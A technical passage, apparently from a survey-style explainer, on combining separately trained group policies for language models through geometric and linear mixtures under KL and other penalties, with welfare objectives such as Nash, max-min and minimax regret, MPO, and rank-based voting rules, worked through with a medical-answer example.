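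The proof assumes that all group policies share the same reference model. If each group's policy started from its own reference model instead, the product would also contain a geometric mixture of those references. The merged policy would still be optimal, but under a penalty that keeps it close to this mixed reference, which might not be a model anyone has tested.

The proof also assumes that each group policy is the exact optimum among all possible policies. A neural network can't represent every policy, and developers usually stop training before it converges. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) adds that developers sometimes use reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, in which case the formula for π_k doesn't apply.

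The formula uses the probabilities of whole responses. Rescaling the product into a probability distribution would require summing it over every possible response, which is infeasible. Because a language model generates one token at a time, a developer can instead multiply the policies' next-token probabilities at each step. This avoids the sum but generally produces a different policy.

Finally, the groups must use the same β. Suppose group 2's policy comes from a run with β₂ = 0.5 while group 1's still comes from β₁ = 0.25. Group 2's policy is then less extreme, with probabilities of 0.013 for the cautious answer, 0.721 for the blunt one and 0.265 for the balanced one. An equal-weight geometric mixture now gives the cautious answer 36% of the time, the blunt one 5% and the balanced one 59%. Group 1's expected reward is 1.61, while group 2's is 0.99.

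This happens because π_k contains r_k divided by β_k. If the developer uses w_k as the exponent, group k's reward enters the mixture with a weight proportional to w_k/β_k. Here the effective weights are two thirds and one third, with the smaller weight on the group with the stronger penalty.

To correct this, the developer chooses a target β for the merged policy and gives each group policy the exponent

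α_k = w_k · β_k / β

These exponents may not sum to one. Every group policy contains one copy of the reference policy, so the product contains Σα_k copies where the optimum has exactly one. Hamidieh and colleagues give the general form, which restores the balance with a power of the reference:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 − Σα_k) · Π_k π_k(y)^(α_k)

With a target β of 0.25, the exponents in the example are 0.5 for group 1, 1 for group 2 and −0.5 for the reference, and the result is again the original mixture. The reference's exponent has no effect here because the reference is uniform, but it would matter with a real language model. The two group terms together contain the reference raised to the power 1.5. If the reference makes one response ten times as likely as another, that power makes it about 32 times as likely, whatever the groups prefer.

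The developer can avoid the extra factor by setting the target β to the weighted average of the groups' values, Σ w_k · β_k. In the example, this average is 0.375 and the exponents are one third and two thirds. The merged policy then stays closer to the reference and gives the balanced answer 65% of the time. In other methods, the reference can't cancel. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines attributes such as "emotional" and "concise" for one user with weights whose squares sum to one, so it always keeps the base model as a separate factor.

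Halving group 2's scores would have had the same effect on its policy as doubling its β. Merging policies therefore doesn't avoid the problem of putting groups on a common scale, because the spread of a group's scores still determines how far its policy moves from the reference.

### Why some penalty is necessary

Shi and colleagues show what goes wrong without a penalty. There are two groups and four possible responses, and the rewards fit one of two cases:

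| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, case A | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Group 2, case A | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Group 1, case B | 1 | −1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group 2, case B | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

With equal weights, the best compromise is response 4 in case A and response 3 in case B. But without a penalty, group 1's policy always gives response 1 and group 2's always gives response 2, in both cases. A merging method that receives only the policies must therefore return the same output in both cases, and that output can't be the best compromise in both. The method can guarantee an average reward of at most 0.25, by splitting its probability equally between responses 3 and 4, although 0.5 is possible in each case. A developer with the reward models would find the best compromise in either case.

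A KL penalty solves the problem because each group's policy then contains information about every response. With a uniform reference and β = 0.25, group 1's policy in case A gives response 4 a probability of 0.117 and response 3 a probability of 0.016. The equal-weight geometric mixture gives response 4 a probability of 0.71.

The difference between a group's rewards for two responses equals β times the difference in log(π_k/π_ref). In the medical example, group 1's policy makes the balanced answer about 403 times as likely as the blunt one. Multiplying log 403 by β = 0.25 gives 1.5, the difference between the two answers' rewards. The policy therefore determines group 1's whole reward function, apart from a constant.

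The formula holds for any positive β, but a very small β makes the mixture hard to get right in practice. With β = 0.05, group 1's policy in the medical example would give the balanced answer about once in 22,000 responses and the blunt answer about four times in a billion billion. Training would almost never sample the blunt answer, so it would be very unlikely to learn that answer's probability accurately, and the mixture depends on that probability.

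### Penalties other than KL

The KL penalty belongs to a family called f-divergences. These measure the distance between two policies by averaging a convex function f of their ratio, with f(1) = 0:

β · Σ_y π_ref(y) · f(π(y)/π_ref(y))

The function f(t) = t · log t gives the penalty KL(π ‖ π_ref), which is called reverse KL to distinguish it from forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π). For a general f, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

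r_k(y) = β · f′(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) + a constant

Shi and colleagues use this equation to turn each group policy back into a reward, average the rewards, and turn the average into a policy. The merged policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( Σ_k w_k · f′(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) − c )

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of f′, and c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With reverse KL, f′ is a logarithm and its inverse is an exponential, so averaging the logarithms produces the geometric mixture. Other penalties produce other mixtures:

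| Penalty | f′(t) | f′(t) as t approaches 0 | Merged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log t + 1 | −∞ | Π π_k^(w_k), rescaled |
| Forward KL | −1/t | −∞ | π_ref / (c + Σ w_k · π_ref/π_k) |
| α-divergence, 0 < α < 1 | (1 − t^(−α))/α | −∞ | π_ref · (αc + Σ w_k · (π_ref/π_k)^α)^(−1/α) |
| Chi-squared | 2(t − 1) | −2 | Policies don't always determine it |
| Total variation | −½ below 1, +½ above 1 | −½ | Policies don't always determine it |

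The third column contains the barrier condition. Shi and colleagues call f a barrier function if its derivative doesn't exist at zero. For the penalties in the table that satisfy this condition, the derivative falls without limit as a response's probability approaches zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains the effect for reverse KL. If a policy never gives some response that the reference sometimes gives, moving a small probability ε to that response changes the expected reward by an amount proportional to ε but improves the penalty term by about β · ε · log(1/ε). The logarithm grows without limit as ε shrinks, so for a small enough ε the improvement outweighs any lost reward, however bad the response is. An optimal policy therefore gives some probability to every response that the reference sometimes gives.

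With chi-squared, the optimal policy can give an answer zero probability. Group 1's optimal policy in the medical example would be 0.667, 0 and 0.333. Any score of 1 or less for the blunt answer leads to a probability of zero, so the policy would be the same if group 1 had scored it at 1, 0 or −100. The policy no longer shows whether group 1 mildly dislikes the blunt answer or finds it intolerable, and a good compromise depends on that difference.

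Shi and colleagues study methods that merge policies using only the weights, the group policies and the reference. They prove that for any such method, any penalty that isn't a barrier, and at least four responses, the merged policy can fall short of another policy by any chosen amount under some rewards. The rewards in the proof depend on the method and grow with the shortfall. The theorem therefore rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that merging usually fails under these penalties.

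Some penalties that satisfy the barrier condition are easier to use than others. With reverse KL, the constant c only rescales the probabilities, but with forward KL it is in the denominator, and the developer has to solve for it by considering all possible responses. In the medical example with forward KL, the correct merged policy gives the balanced answer 73% of the time, while leaving out c and rescaling afterwards gives 48%.

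Shi and colleagues leave the constant out of their decoding method. They justify this with a different goal: finding the response most likely under the reference policy among those whose combined reward reaches a threshold. The top response under the simplified formula solves that problem for some threshold. This supports using the formula to pick one best response, but not to sample from the optimal policy.

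### When the group policies are imperfect

Shi and colleagues also bound the loss from merging imperfect policies under reverse KL. Let p_k be the exact optimum for group k and π_k the policy that training actually produced. The bound uses two numbers. L is the largest difference between log p_k(y) and log π_k(y) for any group, prompt and response. C is an upper limit on KL(π_ref ‖ π_k) and KL(π_ref ‖ p_k), so it is large if a group policy nearly eliminates responses that the reference often gives. The KL divergence from the merged policy to the true optimum is then at most

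2 · exp(C) · L

By the regret identity, multiplying this by β gives the loss in units of reward.

The factor exp(C) makes the bound very loose. In the medical example, C is about 2.4, so exp(C) is about 11. If every probability in the group policies is within about 10% of its correct value, L is 0.1 and the bound on the loss is 0.53 in reward units, which is more than each group's regret of 0.47 under the exact mixture. Shi and colleagues argue that C is small in practice because developers stop training early. But early stopping only keeps π_k close to the reference. It doesn't change the exact optimum p_k, which C must also cover, and it can increase L by leaving π_k further from p_k.

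Treating an imperfect policy as optimal for a slightly different reward gives a tighter bound. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that any policy π is the exact optimum for the reward β · log(π/π_ref). The geometric mixture of imperfect policies is therefore exactly optimal for the weighted sum of these implied rewards. If no log-probability is off by more than L, the implied sum differs from the true one by at most β · L, apart from a constant. A result by Hamidieh and colleagues then limits the KL divergence here to the smaller of 2L and L²/2, without the factor exp(C). With L = 0.1, the loss in the example is at most 0.00125.

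Even this bound is weak for long responses, because L applies to whole responses and the errors in individual tokens add up. If the log-probability of each of 500 tokens is off by 0.01 in the same direction, L is 5, and the limit on the loss in reward units is 10β, or 2.5 at the β of the example. L also covers every possible response, including ones nobody will ever see. Hamidieh and colleagues show that for small errors, the loss depends mainly on how much the error varies among the responses the merged policy gives. A developer can estimate this variation from samples, but may miss a rare response with a very large error.

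Hamidieh and colleagues also tested how well the formula predicts real training. They trained versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, on separate rewards, merged them, and compared the result with a model trained on the weighted sum of those rewards. The rewards were text attributes such as readability and vocabulary diversity, or the scores of public reward models, so none of them represented a group of people. They also merged the policies token by token, which adds a separate error.

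For all 43 weighted sums, the merged policy was closer to the directly trained policy than the reference policy was when the policies came from PPO or GRPO, a related reinforcement learning method. With public reward models, merging achieved between 78% and 108% of direct training's reward increase. In a separate test on mathematics problems, with rewards for correctness and length, the merged policies came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length.

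For the text attributes, the merged policies at first stayed too close to the reference. The formula assumes that rewards keep their original scale, but GRPO divides them by their standard deviation within each prompt, so it trains about as hard on an average of several rewards as on a single one. Hamidieh and colleagues had to strengthen the merged policy to compensate, and it then achieved 83% to 100% of the increase in reward. A developer who merges group policies from GRPO would face the same problem, because using the same β in every run doesn't ensure the same effective penalty.

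DPO gave worse results. After a similar adjustment, the merged policies earned roughly the same reward as the directly trained ones. However, they were closer to the directly trained policies than the reference policy was in only 13 of 32 cases. DPO trained these models on fixed pairs of responses, which may leave the probabilities of other responses poorly determined. The geometric mixture depends on those probabilities being accurate, so DPO may be a poor basis for merging, even though it is otherwise a simple way to train a policy for each group.

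## Which welfare objectives each route can reach

Utilitarian welfare with equal groups fixes the weights in advance, so a developer who has the group policies can multiply them together immediately. Max-min and Nash welfare rank outcomes without specifying weights, so the developer has to find weights that lead to the best outcome. Such weights exist when the welfare function applies to the groups' regularised values, but generally not when it combines the groups' scores for each individual response.

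### Every efficient compromise is a geometric mixture

A policy is efficient if no other policy raises one group's regularised value without lowering another's. The outcomes of the efficient policies make up the Pareto frontier. The following derivation shows that if all groups share the same reference policy and β, the efficient policies are exactly the geometric mixtures of the group policies.

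1. Each J_k is concave in π. Suppose the developer blends two policies by averaging their probabilities. The blend's expected reward is the average of the two expected rewards, while its KL penalty is at most the average of the two penalties. Its regularised value is therefore at least the average of the two values, and strictly higher if the policies differ.
2. Plot each policy as a point with coordinates J₁, …, J_K, and add every point that is worse for all groups. By step 1, this region is convex, which means that it has no dents. For any point on the edge of a convex region, there are weights under which no point of the region has a higher weighted sum. The weights can't be negative here, because the region extends downwards without limit, and the developer can rescale them to add up to one. Every efficient policy thus maximises Σ w_k · J_k for some weights.
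3. All groups subtract the same penalty, so Σ w_k · J_k is just the regularised value for the combined reward Σ w_k · r_k. Its only maximiser is the geometric mixture with exponents w_k.

Conversely, no other policy can be at least as good as a geometric mixture for every group. Such a policy would have a weighted sum at least as high as the mixture's, but the mixture is the only policy that maximises that sum.

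Suppose a welfare function of the J_k never falls when a group's value rises. Replacing an inefficient policy with an efficient one that is at least as good for every group then can't reduce welfare, so at least one of the best policies is a geometric mixture. Wang and colleagues prove this for a version of max-min, and the derivation extends it to Nash welfare and every other such function. The derivation also shows that drawing a group at random and answering with its policy, which a developer might do to give groups proportional shares, is generally inefficient by this standard.

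Because J_k is an average over all prompts, an efficient policy must use the same group weights for every prompt. Suppose a developer instead gives group 1 a weight of 0.8 on medical questions and 0.2 on legal ones, and gives group 2 the remainder. A small change to the medical answers can then bring group 2 about four units for each unit group 1 loses, and a small change to the legal answers can do the reverse. Making both changes would leave each group about three units better off. Weights that depend on the prompt can still make sense if different people ask the medical and legal questions, because an average over all prompts is then a poor measure of anyone's experience.

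The frontier is measured in regularised values, so some policies lie beyond it when the developer counts reward alone, such as always giving the balanced answer in the medical example. A developer can get closer to that outcome by lowering the target β, which makes the exponents add up to more than one. The derivation also assumes that every possible policy is available. With a neural network, the outcomes that training can reach may form a non-convex region, and some of its efficient points may not maximise any weighted sum.

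### Finding the weights

Let W be a differentiable welfare function, and suppose that π* is the best policy. A small step from π* towards any other policy can't raise W. To first order, such a step changes W by the sum of the changes in J_k, each multiplied by ∂W/∂J_k, so π* must also maximise the weighted sum with

w_k ∝ ∂W/∂J_k, evaluated at π*

For Nash welfare, it is easier to work with the logarithm, which is the average of log J_k. Its derivative with respect to J_k is proportional to 1/J_k, which gives

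w_k = (1/J_k) / Σ_j (1/J_j)

The Nash rule weights each group in inverse proportion to its value J_k, so a group with half the value of another gets twice the weight. All the J_k have to be positive. For a power mean with exponent p, the weights are proportional to J_k^(p−1), which gives equal weighting at p = 1 and the Nash rule at p = 0. Lower exponents shift more weight to the groups with the lowest values.

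The formula is circular because each J_k depends on the policy, which depends on the weights. A developer can start with equal weights, estimate each group's value under the resulting mixture, move the weights part of the way towards the values the formula gives, and repeat. Each round needs new samples from the mixture but no new training.

Max-min welfare has no derivative where two groups tie for the lowest value, and the best policy is often at such a tie. The condition is then that every group with a positive weight has the lowest value.

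Suppose group 2's reward model in the medical example now gives half its former scores, so the cautious, blunt and balanced answers score 0, 1 and 0.75. Group 1's scores are still 2, 0 and 1.5, and β is still 0.25. Group 1's own policy is worth 1.76 to group 1, and group 2's own policy is worth 0.81 to group 2. The table shows the best geometric mixture for four objectives. The last, minimax regret, minimizes the largest regret of any group.

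| Objective | Weight on group 1 | Cautious / blunt / balanced | Values, groups 1 / 2 | Regrets, groups 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 0.36 / 0.05 / 0.59 | 1.54 / 0.42 | 0.22 / 0.38 |
| Minimax regret | 0.43 | 0.28 / 0.08 / 0.64 | 1.45 / 0.50 | 0.31 / 0.31 |
| Nash | 0.33 | 0.17 / 0.18 / 0.65 | 1.26 / 0.62 | 0.49 / 0.19 |
| Max-min | 0.15 | 0.05 / 0.46 / 0.48 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.04 |

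With the original scores, the two groups were mirror images and all four objectives weighted each group one half. Halving group 2's scores leaves its ranking of the three answers unchanged, but the objectives now lead to different policies. The utilitarian mixture favours group 1, while max-min strongly favours group 2. No policy is worth more than 0.81 to group 2, so max-min gives up 0.99 of group 1's value to bring group 2 within 0.04 of its best. Nash welfare almost cancels the halving by giving group 2 about twice the weight, so the cautious and blunt answers remain about equally likely. The cancellation would be exact without the KL penalty, which doesn't shrink with the scores.

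The penalty also allows weights to determine a single policy. Without it (β = 0), max-min in this example requires the blunt answer 43% of the time and the balanced one 57% of the time, which gives each group an average of 0.86. The weights that support this outcome are 1/7 for group 1 and 6/7 for group 2. But the blunt and balanced answers have the same combined score at those weights, so training on the weighted sum could produce any blend of the two.

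This qualifies Xiong and Singh's objection that linear aggregation rules out policies that favour the worst-served objective. Under a KL penalty, some weighted sum does lead to the max-min policy, but the developer can't know the weights before finding out how the groups fare. The developer may be able to estimate them from a run of MaxMin-RLHF, which trains on only the worst-off group at each step. If its policy settles near the optimum, the updates for different groups must roughly cancel over time, so the share of steps spent on each group should approximate that group's weight. In the example, about 15% of the steps would go to group 1.

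### Combining scores for each response

The frontier result doesn't cover rules that combine the groups' scores response by response. If the reward for a response is its lowest score from any group, the best policy is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp(min_k r_k(y) / β)

The exponential of the lowest score is the lowest of the exponentials, and π_ref(y) · exp(r_k(y)/β) equals Z_k · π_k(y). The best policy is therefore proportional to

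min_k Z_k · π_k(y)

With the original scores in the medical example, the minimum score across groups is 0 for the cautious and blunt answers and 1.5 for the balanced one. The policy trained on this minimum gives the balanced answer a probability of 0.995. The equal-weight geometric mixture gives it 0.787, the highest probability possible with weights that sum to one. Each group gets more reward from the policy trained on the minimum, but after subtracting the penalty, each group's value is 1.232 under that policy and 1.285 under the mixture.

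In this case, a developer could still get the same policy from a weighted sum by cutting β to a third, because the example is so symmetrical. That no longer works if the model can also give an evasive answer that scores 0.5 with both groups. The evasive answer's minimum score is 0.5, while the cautious and blunt answers each have a minimum of 0, so the policy trained on the minimum prefers the evasive answer to both. A weighted sum scores the cautious answer 2w and the blunt one 2(1 − w), where w is group 1's weight. At least one of these is always 1 or more, while the evasive answer always scores 0.5, so no geometric mixture with fixed non-negative weights can rank the evasive answer above both, whatever β is.

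Xiong and Singh note that a nonlinear aggregate of this kind has no simple closed form in terms of the separately trained policies. The formula with min_k Z_k · π_k comes close, but it needs the constants Z_k, which the policies don't contain. A developer who kept the reward models can recover these constants, because β · log Z_k equals r_k(y) − β · log(π_k(y)/π_ref(y)) for any response y. Generating text from the result is harder. The group with the lowest Z_k · π_k for a whole response may not have the lowest value for the response's first few words, so taking the minimum at each token produces a different policy. The reward route only needs a score for each finished response, and PPO can use any rule that produces such a score.

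The choice between the two kinds of objective depends on who reads the answers. If each group uses the model thousands of times, the group's average value is a reasonable measure of how well the model serves it, and the frontier result applies. If everybody gets the same answer, as with a public statement or a school textbook, a different answer elsewhere doesn't make up for one that a group finds intolerable. The per-response minimum gives some protection against such answers, but it also leads to more bland answers like the evasive one.

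### MPO and the largest regret

MPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, finds max-min weights without reinforcement learning. Its starting point is that the value of the worst-off group is also the lowest weighted average of all the groups' values, since the lowest average puts all the weight on that group. Max-min can therefore be written as a game in which the developer chooses a policy and an opponent chooses weights. The weighted sum is linear in the weights and concave in the policy, so Sion's minimax theorem allows the two choices to change places:

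max_π min_k J_k(π) = min_w max_π Σ_k w_k · J_k(π)

On the right-hand side, the developer chooses a policy after the weights are set, and the best policy for any weights is already known to be the geometric mixture. The remaining task is to find the K weights that minimize the weighted sum this best policy achieves.

Wang and colleagues apply this to the rewards they have normalised by subtracting β · log Z_k, which makes each group's value the negative of its regret. Maximising the lowest normalised value is therefore the same as minimising the largest regret. The quantity to minimise over the weights becomes the average over prompts of

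log Σ_y Π_k π_k(y)^(w_k)

which contains only the group policies. Multiplied by −β, this is the average regret that remains when the developer uses the best mixture for those weights. MPO thus looks for the weights at which the unavoidable regret is greatest.

Wang and colleagues present MPO as an alternative to MaxMin-RLHF, but the normalisation gives the two methods different objectives. In the table above, plain max-min puts a weight of 0.15 on group 1 and gives both groups a value of 0.77. MPO's objective puts a weight of 0.43 on group 1 and gives the groups values of 1.45 and 0.50, so the lowest value under MPO is below the lowest under plain max-min.

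A good argument for the change is that plain max-min depends on the arbitrary constant in each group's reward. If all of group 1's scores in the example rose by 1, group 1's value would exceed group 2's even under group 2's own policy, so plain max-min would choose that policy for everyone. The regrets and MPO's weights would stay the same.

The normalisation doesn't correct for differences in spread between groups. Wang and colleagues' proposition shows only that no group's normalised scores can lie entirely above or below another's, although they describe the normalisation as projecting the rewards onto a shared scale. In the example, the normalised scores run from −1.76 to 0.24 for group 1 and from −0.81 to 0.19 for group 2. Group 1's range is still twice as wide, so group 1 gets more of what it wants. Regret is also a questionable standard when scores are comparable across groups. If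 a group does badly under every policy, its regret can be small, and minimax regret then gives it no special protection. With survey-based rewards that mean the same thing for every group, a developer might prefer plain max-min and would have to keep the constants.

The search for the weights uses mirror descent, a form of gradient descent suited to quantities that must stay positive and add up to one. It proceeds as follows:

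1. Start with equal weights.
2. Draw a prompt and a batch of responses from the reference policy. The experiments use 40 responses.
3. Have every group policy compute the probability of each response, and use these probabilities to estimate how the objective changes with each weight.
4. Multiply each weight by exp(−η · its gradient), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
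5. After many rounds, return the average of all the weights along the way.

In step 4, the gradient for group k is its regret under the current mixture divided by −β, plus a term that is the same for all groups. Groups with more regret therefore gain weight. In the example, with equal starting weights and the experiments' step size of 0.02, group 2's weight grows by about 1.3% relative to group 1's in the first round.

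The responses are sampled from the reference policy, so the estimate has to divide by the reference policy's probability of each one. The paper's formula includes this division, but its pseudocode omits it. Following the pseudocode would generally produce different weights, because responses that the reference policy favours would count too much. In the convergence theorem, one part of the error bound shrinks with more rounds, but another shrinks only with a larger batch. Ratios of whole-response probabilities can vary enormously for long texts, so a few of the 40 responses may dominate an estimate.

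### How MPO performed

Wang and colleagues first tested MPO on film reviews with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using positive sentiment and conciseness as the two objectives. The weight on sentiment converged to 0.386, and this mixture did better on MPO's own objective than mixtures with weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. This confirms that the search works with one free weight, but trying a few values by hand would have found nearly the same answer.

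The larger experiment used Qwen 2.5-7B and three attributes, helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with DPO policies trained on separate thirds of a dialogue dataset. The comparison included a rewarded soup with equal weights and MaxMin-RLHF. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the reference model's. The table gives the percentage of wins, leaving out ties:

| β | Method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous | Lowest |
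|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | MPO | 54.9 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 53.1 |
| 0.5 | Rewarded soup | 51.9 | 53.7 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.5 | MaxMin-RLHF | 46.1 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 46.1 |
| 0.1 | MPO | 46.3 | 53.1 | 54.1 | 46.3 |
| 0.1 | Rewarded soup | 44.8 | 59.4 | 56.4 | 44.8 |
| 0.1 | MaxMin-RLHF | 44.6 | 56.1 | 51.4 | 44.6 |

MPO has the highest minimum win rate across the three attributes at both β settings. At β = 0.5 it beats the reference model on all three. At β = 0.1 all three methods lose to the reference model on helpfulness, where MPO leads the soup by 1.5 points, but the soup does better on the other two attributes. The policy trained for helpfulness alone won 53.5% on that attribute at the same β, so the loss appeared when the developers compromised between objectives.

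The experiment can't show that minimax regret is a better objective than max-min. MaxMin-RLHF used PPO with three publicly available reward models, whereas MPO used DPO policies trained on the dialogue data, so the two methods differed in training signal and algorithm as well as in objective. The soup had fixed equal weights while MPO optimised its own, and an optimised soup might have performed as well. The judges measured win rates, which none of the methods directly maximises. The three parties are attributes, so the table provides no evidence about communities that disagree.

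At β = 0.1, the weight on the humour policy fell almost to zero because, as Wang and colleagues explain, the harmlessness policy already scored well on humour. This is normal for a minimax rule, which gives weight only to the parties with the largest regret. With real groups, a community could find that its own policy has no influence on the final model, even though its regret is no larger than the other groups'. It could also lose out if its reward or policy were inaccurate, because its weight would then be based on an incorrect estimate of its regret.

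At β = 0.5, Wang and colleagues left out each of the three policies in turn and optimised the weights for the other two. Each time, the average reward on the missing attribute fell below the reference model's. The average helpfulness reward, for instance, fell from 0.05 standard deviations above the reference model's to 0.11 below it. They also point out that adding an objective means optimising the weights again, though this takes far less work than a PPO run.

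### Projecting onto a target

Xiong and Singh reach other welfare functions by setting a target. They collect the regularised values for all the objectives in a vector J and define the set of acceptable outcomes as

(Σ_k a_k · J_k^p)^(1/p) ≥ c, with every J_k ≥ 0 and p ≤ 1

Here the a_k are importance weights, p sets how much the worst values matter, and c is the required level. The method looks for the policy whose J is closest to this set. Requiring p ≤ 1 makes the set convex, so it always has a single nearest point.

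The projection turns this into a series of weighted sums. In each round, the developer finds the acceptable point nearest to the current values and measures the gap for each objective. Objectives with larger gaps get more weight in the next sum, which a geometric mixture solves without further training. Xiong and Singh prove that versions of the algorithm converge to the best policy as the number of rounds grows.

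The paper introduces the power mean as a way to combine the groups' scores for each response, but its training target applies the power mean to each group's average score. These two versions differ in the same way as the per-response minimum and max-min. The frontier result covers only the version that uses averages, which is why geometric mixtures are enough to solve that version.

The level c needs care. If it is exactly the highest level that any policy can reach, the method finds the policy with the best power mean. If it is lower, many policies meet the target and the method has no reason to prefer the best of them. If it is higher, the method minimises a distance, which is a different objective. For the max-min target, where every value must reach c, a derivation from the distance formula gives weights proportional to each objective's shortfall, c − J_k, or zero if there is no shortfall.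 In the example with halved scores, this has the following effect:

| Target c | Weight on group 1 | Values, groups 1 / 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.77 (highest attainable) | 0.15 | 0.77 / 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 1.29 / 0.60 |
| Very large | Close to 0.50 | Close to 1.54 / 0.42 |

An ambitious target therefore turns max-min into something close to utilitarian welfare, because the shortfalls become nearly equal in proportion. Xiong and Singh prove that, with m objectives, the lowest value is at most (√m + 1) · |c − c*| below the best possible, where c* is the highest attainable level. For c = 1 in the example, the bound is 0.56, but the actual loss is about 0.035.

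The same framework handles groups that put different weights on shared objectives by giving each group its own target set. Under the "consensus" goal, the policy should come as close as possible to the outcomes acceptable to all groups. The other goal is to minimise a power mean of the groups' squared distances from their own target sets, with an exponent q of at least 1. A larger q puts more emphasis on the group furthest from its target. Neither measure gets worse when the objective values rise, so geometric mixtures of the objective policies are again sufficient. However, the framework takes the targets as given, and a group that sets a more demanding target will pull the compromise towards itself.

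Xiong and Singh compare versions of their method with earlier methods by what each requires. Their theoretical algorithms don't need explicit reward models but train policies repeatedly. Their practical algorithm avoids repeated training but relies on reward functions. This reliance is probably hard to avoid, because the target is a level of reward and policies alone determine rewards only up to unknown constants.

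### Voting over policies

Doubling one group's scores can change which policy is best under every objective so far except the unpenalised Nash rule. *Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids this by using only each group's ranking of policies. A policy's rank for group k is the share of all possible policies that are no better for that group. Doubling the group's scores or adding a constant to them leaves every rank unchanged.

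Alamdari and colleagues rank policies by volume because there are infinitely many to count. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all policies fill a many-sided solid called a polytope. A group's average reward is a linear function of the coordinates, so the policies that give the group the same average reward as a given policy lie on a flat cut through that policy's point. The policy's rank for that group is the fraction of the polytope's volume on the side of the cut where the average reward is lower.

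For one prompt with three answers and no KL penalty, the solid is a triangle with an answer at each corner. In the medical example, always giving the balanced answer ranks above exactly three quarters of the triangle for both groups, and no policy ranks above more than three quarters of it for both. If the developer halves group 2's scores, these rankings stay the same, but the unpenalised max-min policy switches to giving the blunt answer 43% of the time.

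Several established voting and fairness rules carry over to these ranks:

| Rule | What it selects | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | A policy that survives when any coalition with x% of the groups can rule out x% of the policies | Efficient, given volume estimates |
| Max-quantile | The policy whose lowest rank is as high as possible | Efficient, given volume estimates |
| Approval | The policy that ranks above a fixed cut-off for the most groups | NP-hard for cut-offs above 7/8 |
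| Borda | The policy with the highest sum of ranks | Unknown, possibly NP-hard |

To find a policy in the veto core with K groups, each group in turn removes the 1/K of the policies that it likes least, and the developer chooses the best policy from those that remain. For max-quantile, Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies for every group, however many groups there are. The proof uses the solid's centre of gravity, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. With a single prompt, the centre of gravity is the policy that picks every answer with equal probability. That policy meets the guarantee while ignoring all preferences, so the algorithm searches for a policy that exceeds the guarantee.

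They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can check one of five warehouses at a time, without any language models. Each simulated agent cares about certain warehouses, and the scale of its penalties is random. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when all agents do equally well, and Nash welfare, both calculated after rescaling every agent's outcomes to run from 0 to 1:

| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash, 10 agents |
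|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Max-min | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, 90% cut-off | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The rank-based rules produce far more equal outcomes. With ten agents, max-quantile has the lowest inequality but somewhat lower Nash welfare than Borda. Much of the rank-based rules' advantage comes from the test's design, though. The utilitarian and max-min rules used raw penalties on deliberately mismatched scales, while the evaluation used rescaled outcomes. The experiment doesn't include max-min on the rescaled outcomes, which would have been a fairer comparison.

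Using these ranks for a language model raises two problems. A KL penalty makes them depend on the scale of each group's scores again, because doubling a group's scores without changing β alters its ranking of policies by regularised value. More seriously, volume depends on how the developer counts responses. Suppose the blunt answer in the medical example has two wordings, and each group values both as it valued the original. Always giving the balanced answer then ranks above 94% of policies for group 1 but only 56% for group 2, so max-quantile would move towards bluntness just because there are more ways to phrase it. For free text, almost all the volume consists of policies that produce gibberish, so ranking above most policies means very little. A developer could instead have the groups rank a limited pool of sensible candidates, such as geometric mixtures with different weights. The developer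 would then have to justify the choice of candidates, because adding more that favour one group changes every group's ranks.

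## Sampling among group policies and distilling them into one model

A developer can also serve all the groups without calculating mixture weights or ranking policies. For each response, the system draws a group at random, with probability w_k for group k, and answers with that group's policy. Users then receive the linear mixture:

m(y) = w₁ · π₁(y) + … + w_K · π_K(y)

Social choice theorists call the equivalent voting rule random dictatorship, because one randomly drawn ballot decides the outcome. In the medical example, equal weights give these results:

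| | Cautious / blunt / balanced | Expected reward, each group | Regret, each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear mixture | 0.440 / 0.440 / 0.119 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| Reference policy | 0.333 / 0.333 / 0.333 | 1.17 | 0.59 |
| Geometric mixture | 0.107 / 0.107 / 0.787 | 1.39 | 0.47 |

A linear mixture averages the group policies' probabilities, so it can't give an answer more often than the group policy that gives it most often. In this example, both group policies give the balanced answer 12% of the time, so the mixture does too, even though both groups score that answer at 1.5 out of 2. Both groups would be better off than with the mixture if they used the untrained reference model, which gives the balanced answer a third of the time.

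### Proportional shares

The linear mixture does guarantee each group something. Its expected reward for group k is the weighted average of what all the group policies are worth to that group. If no reward is negative, the other policies can't pull this average below group k's own contribution:

V_k(m) ≥ w_k · V_k(π_k)

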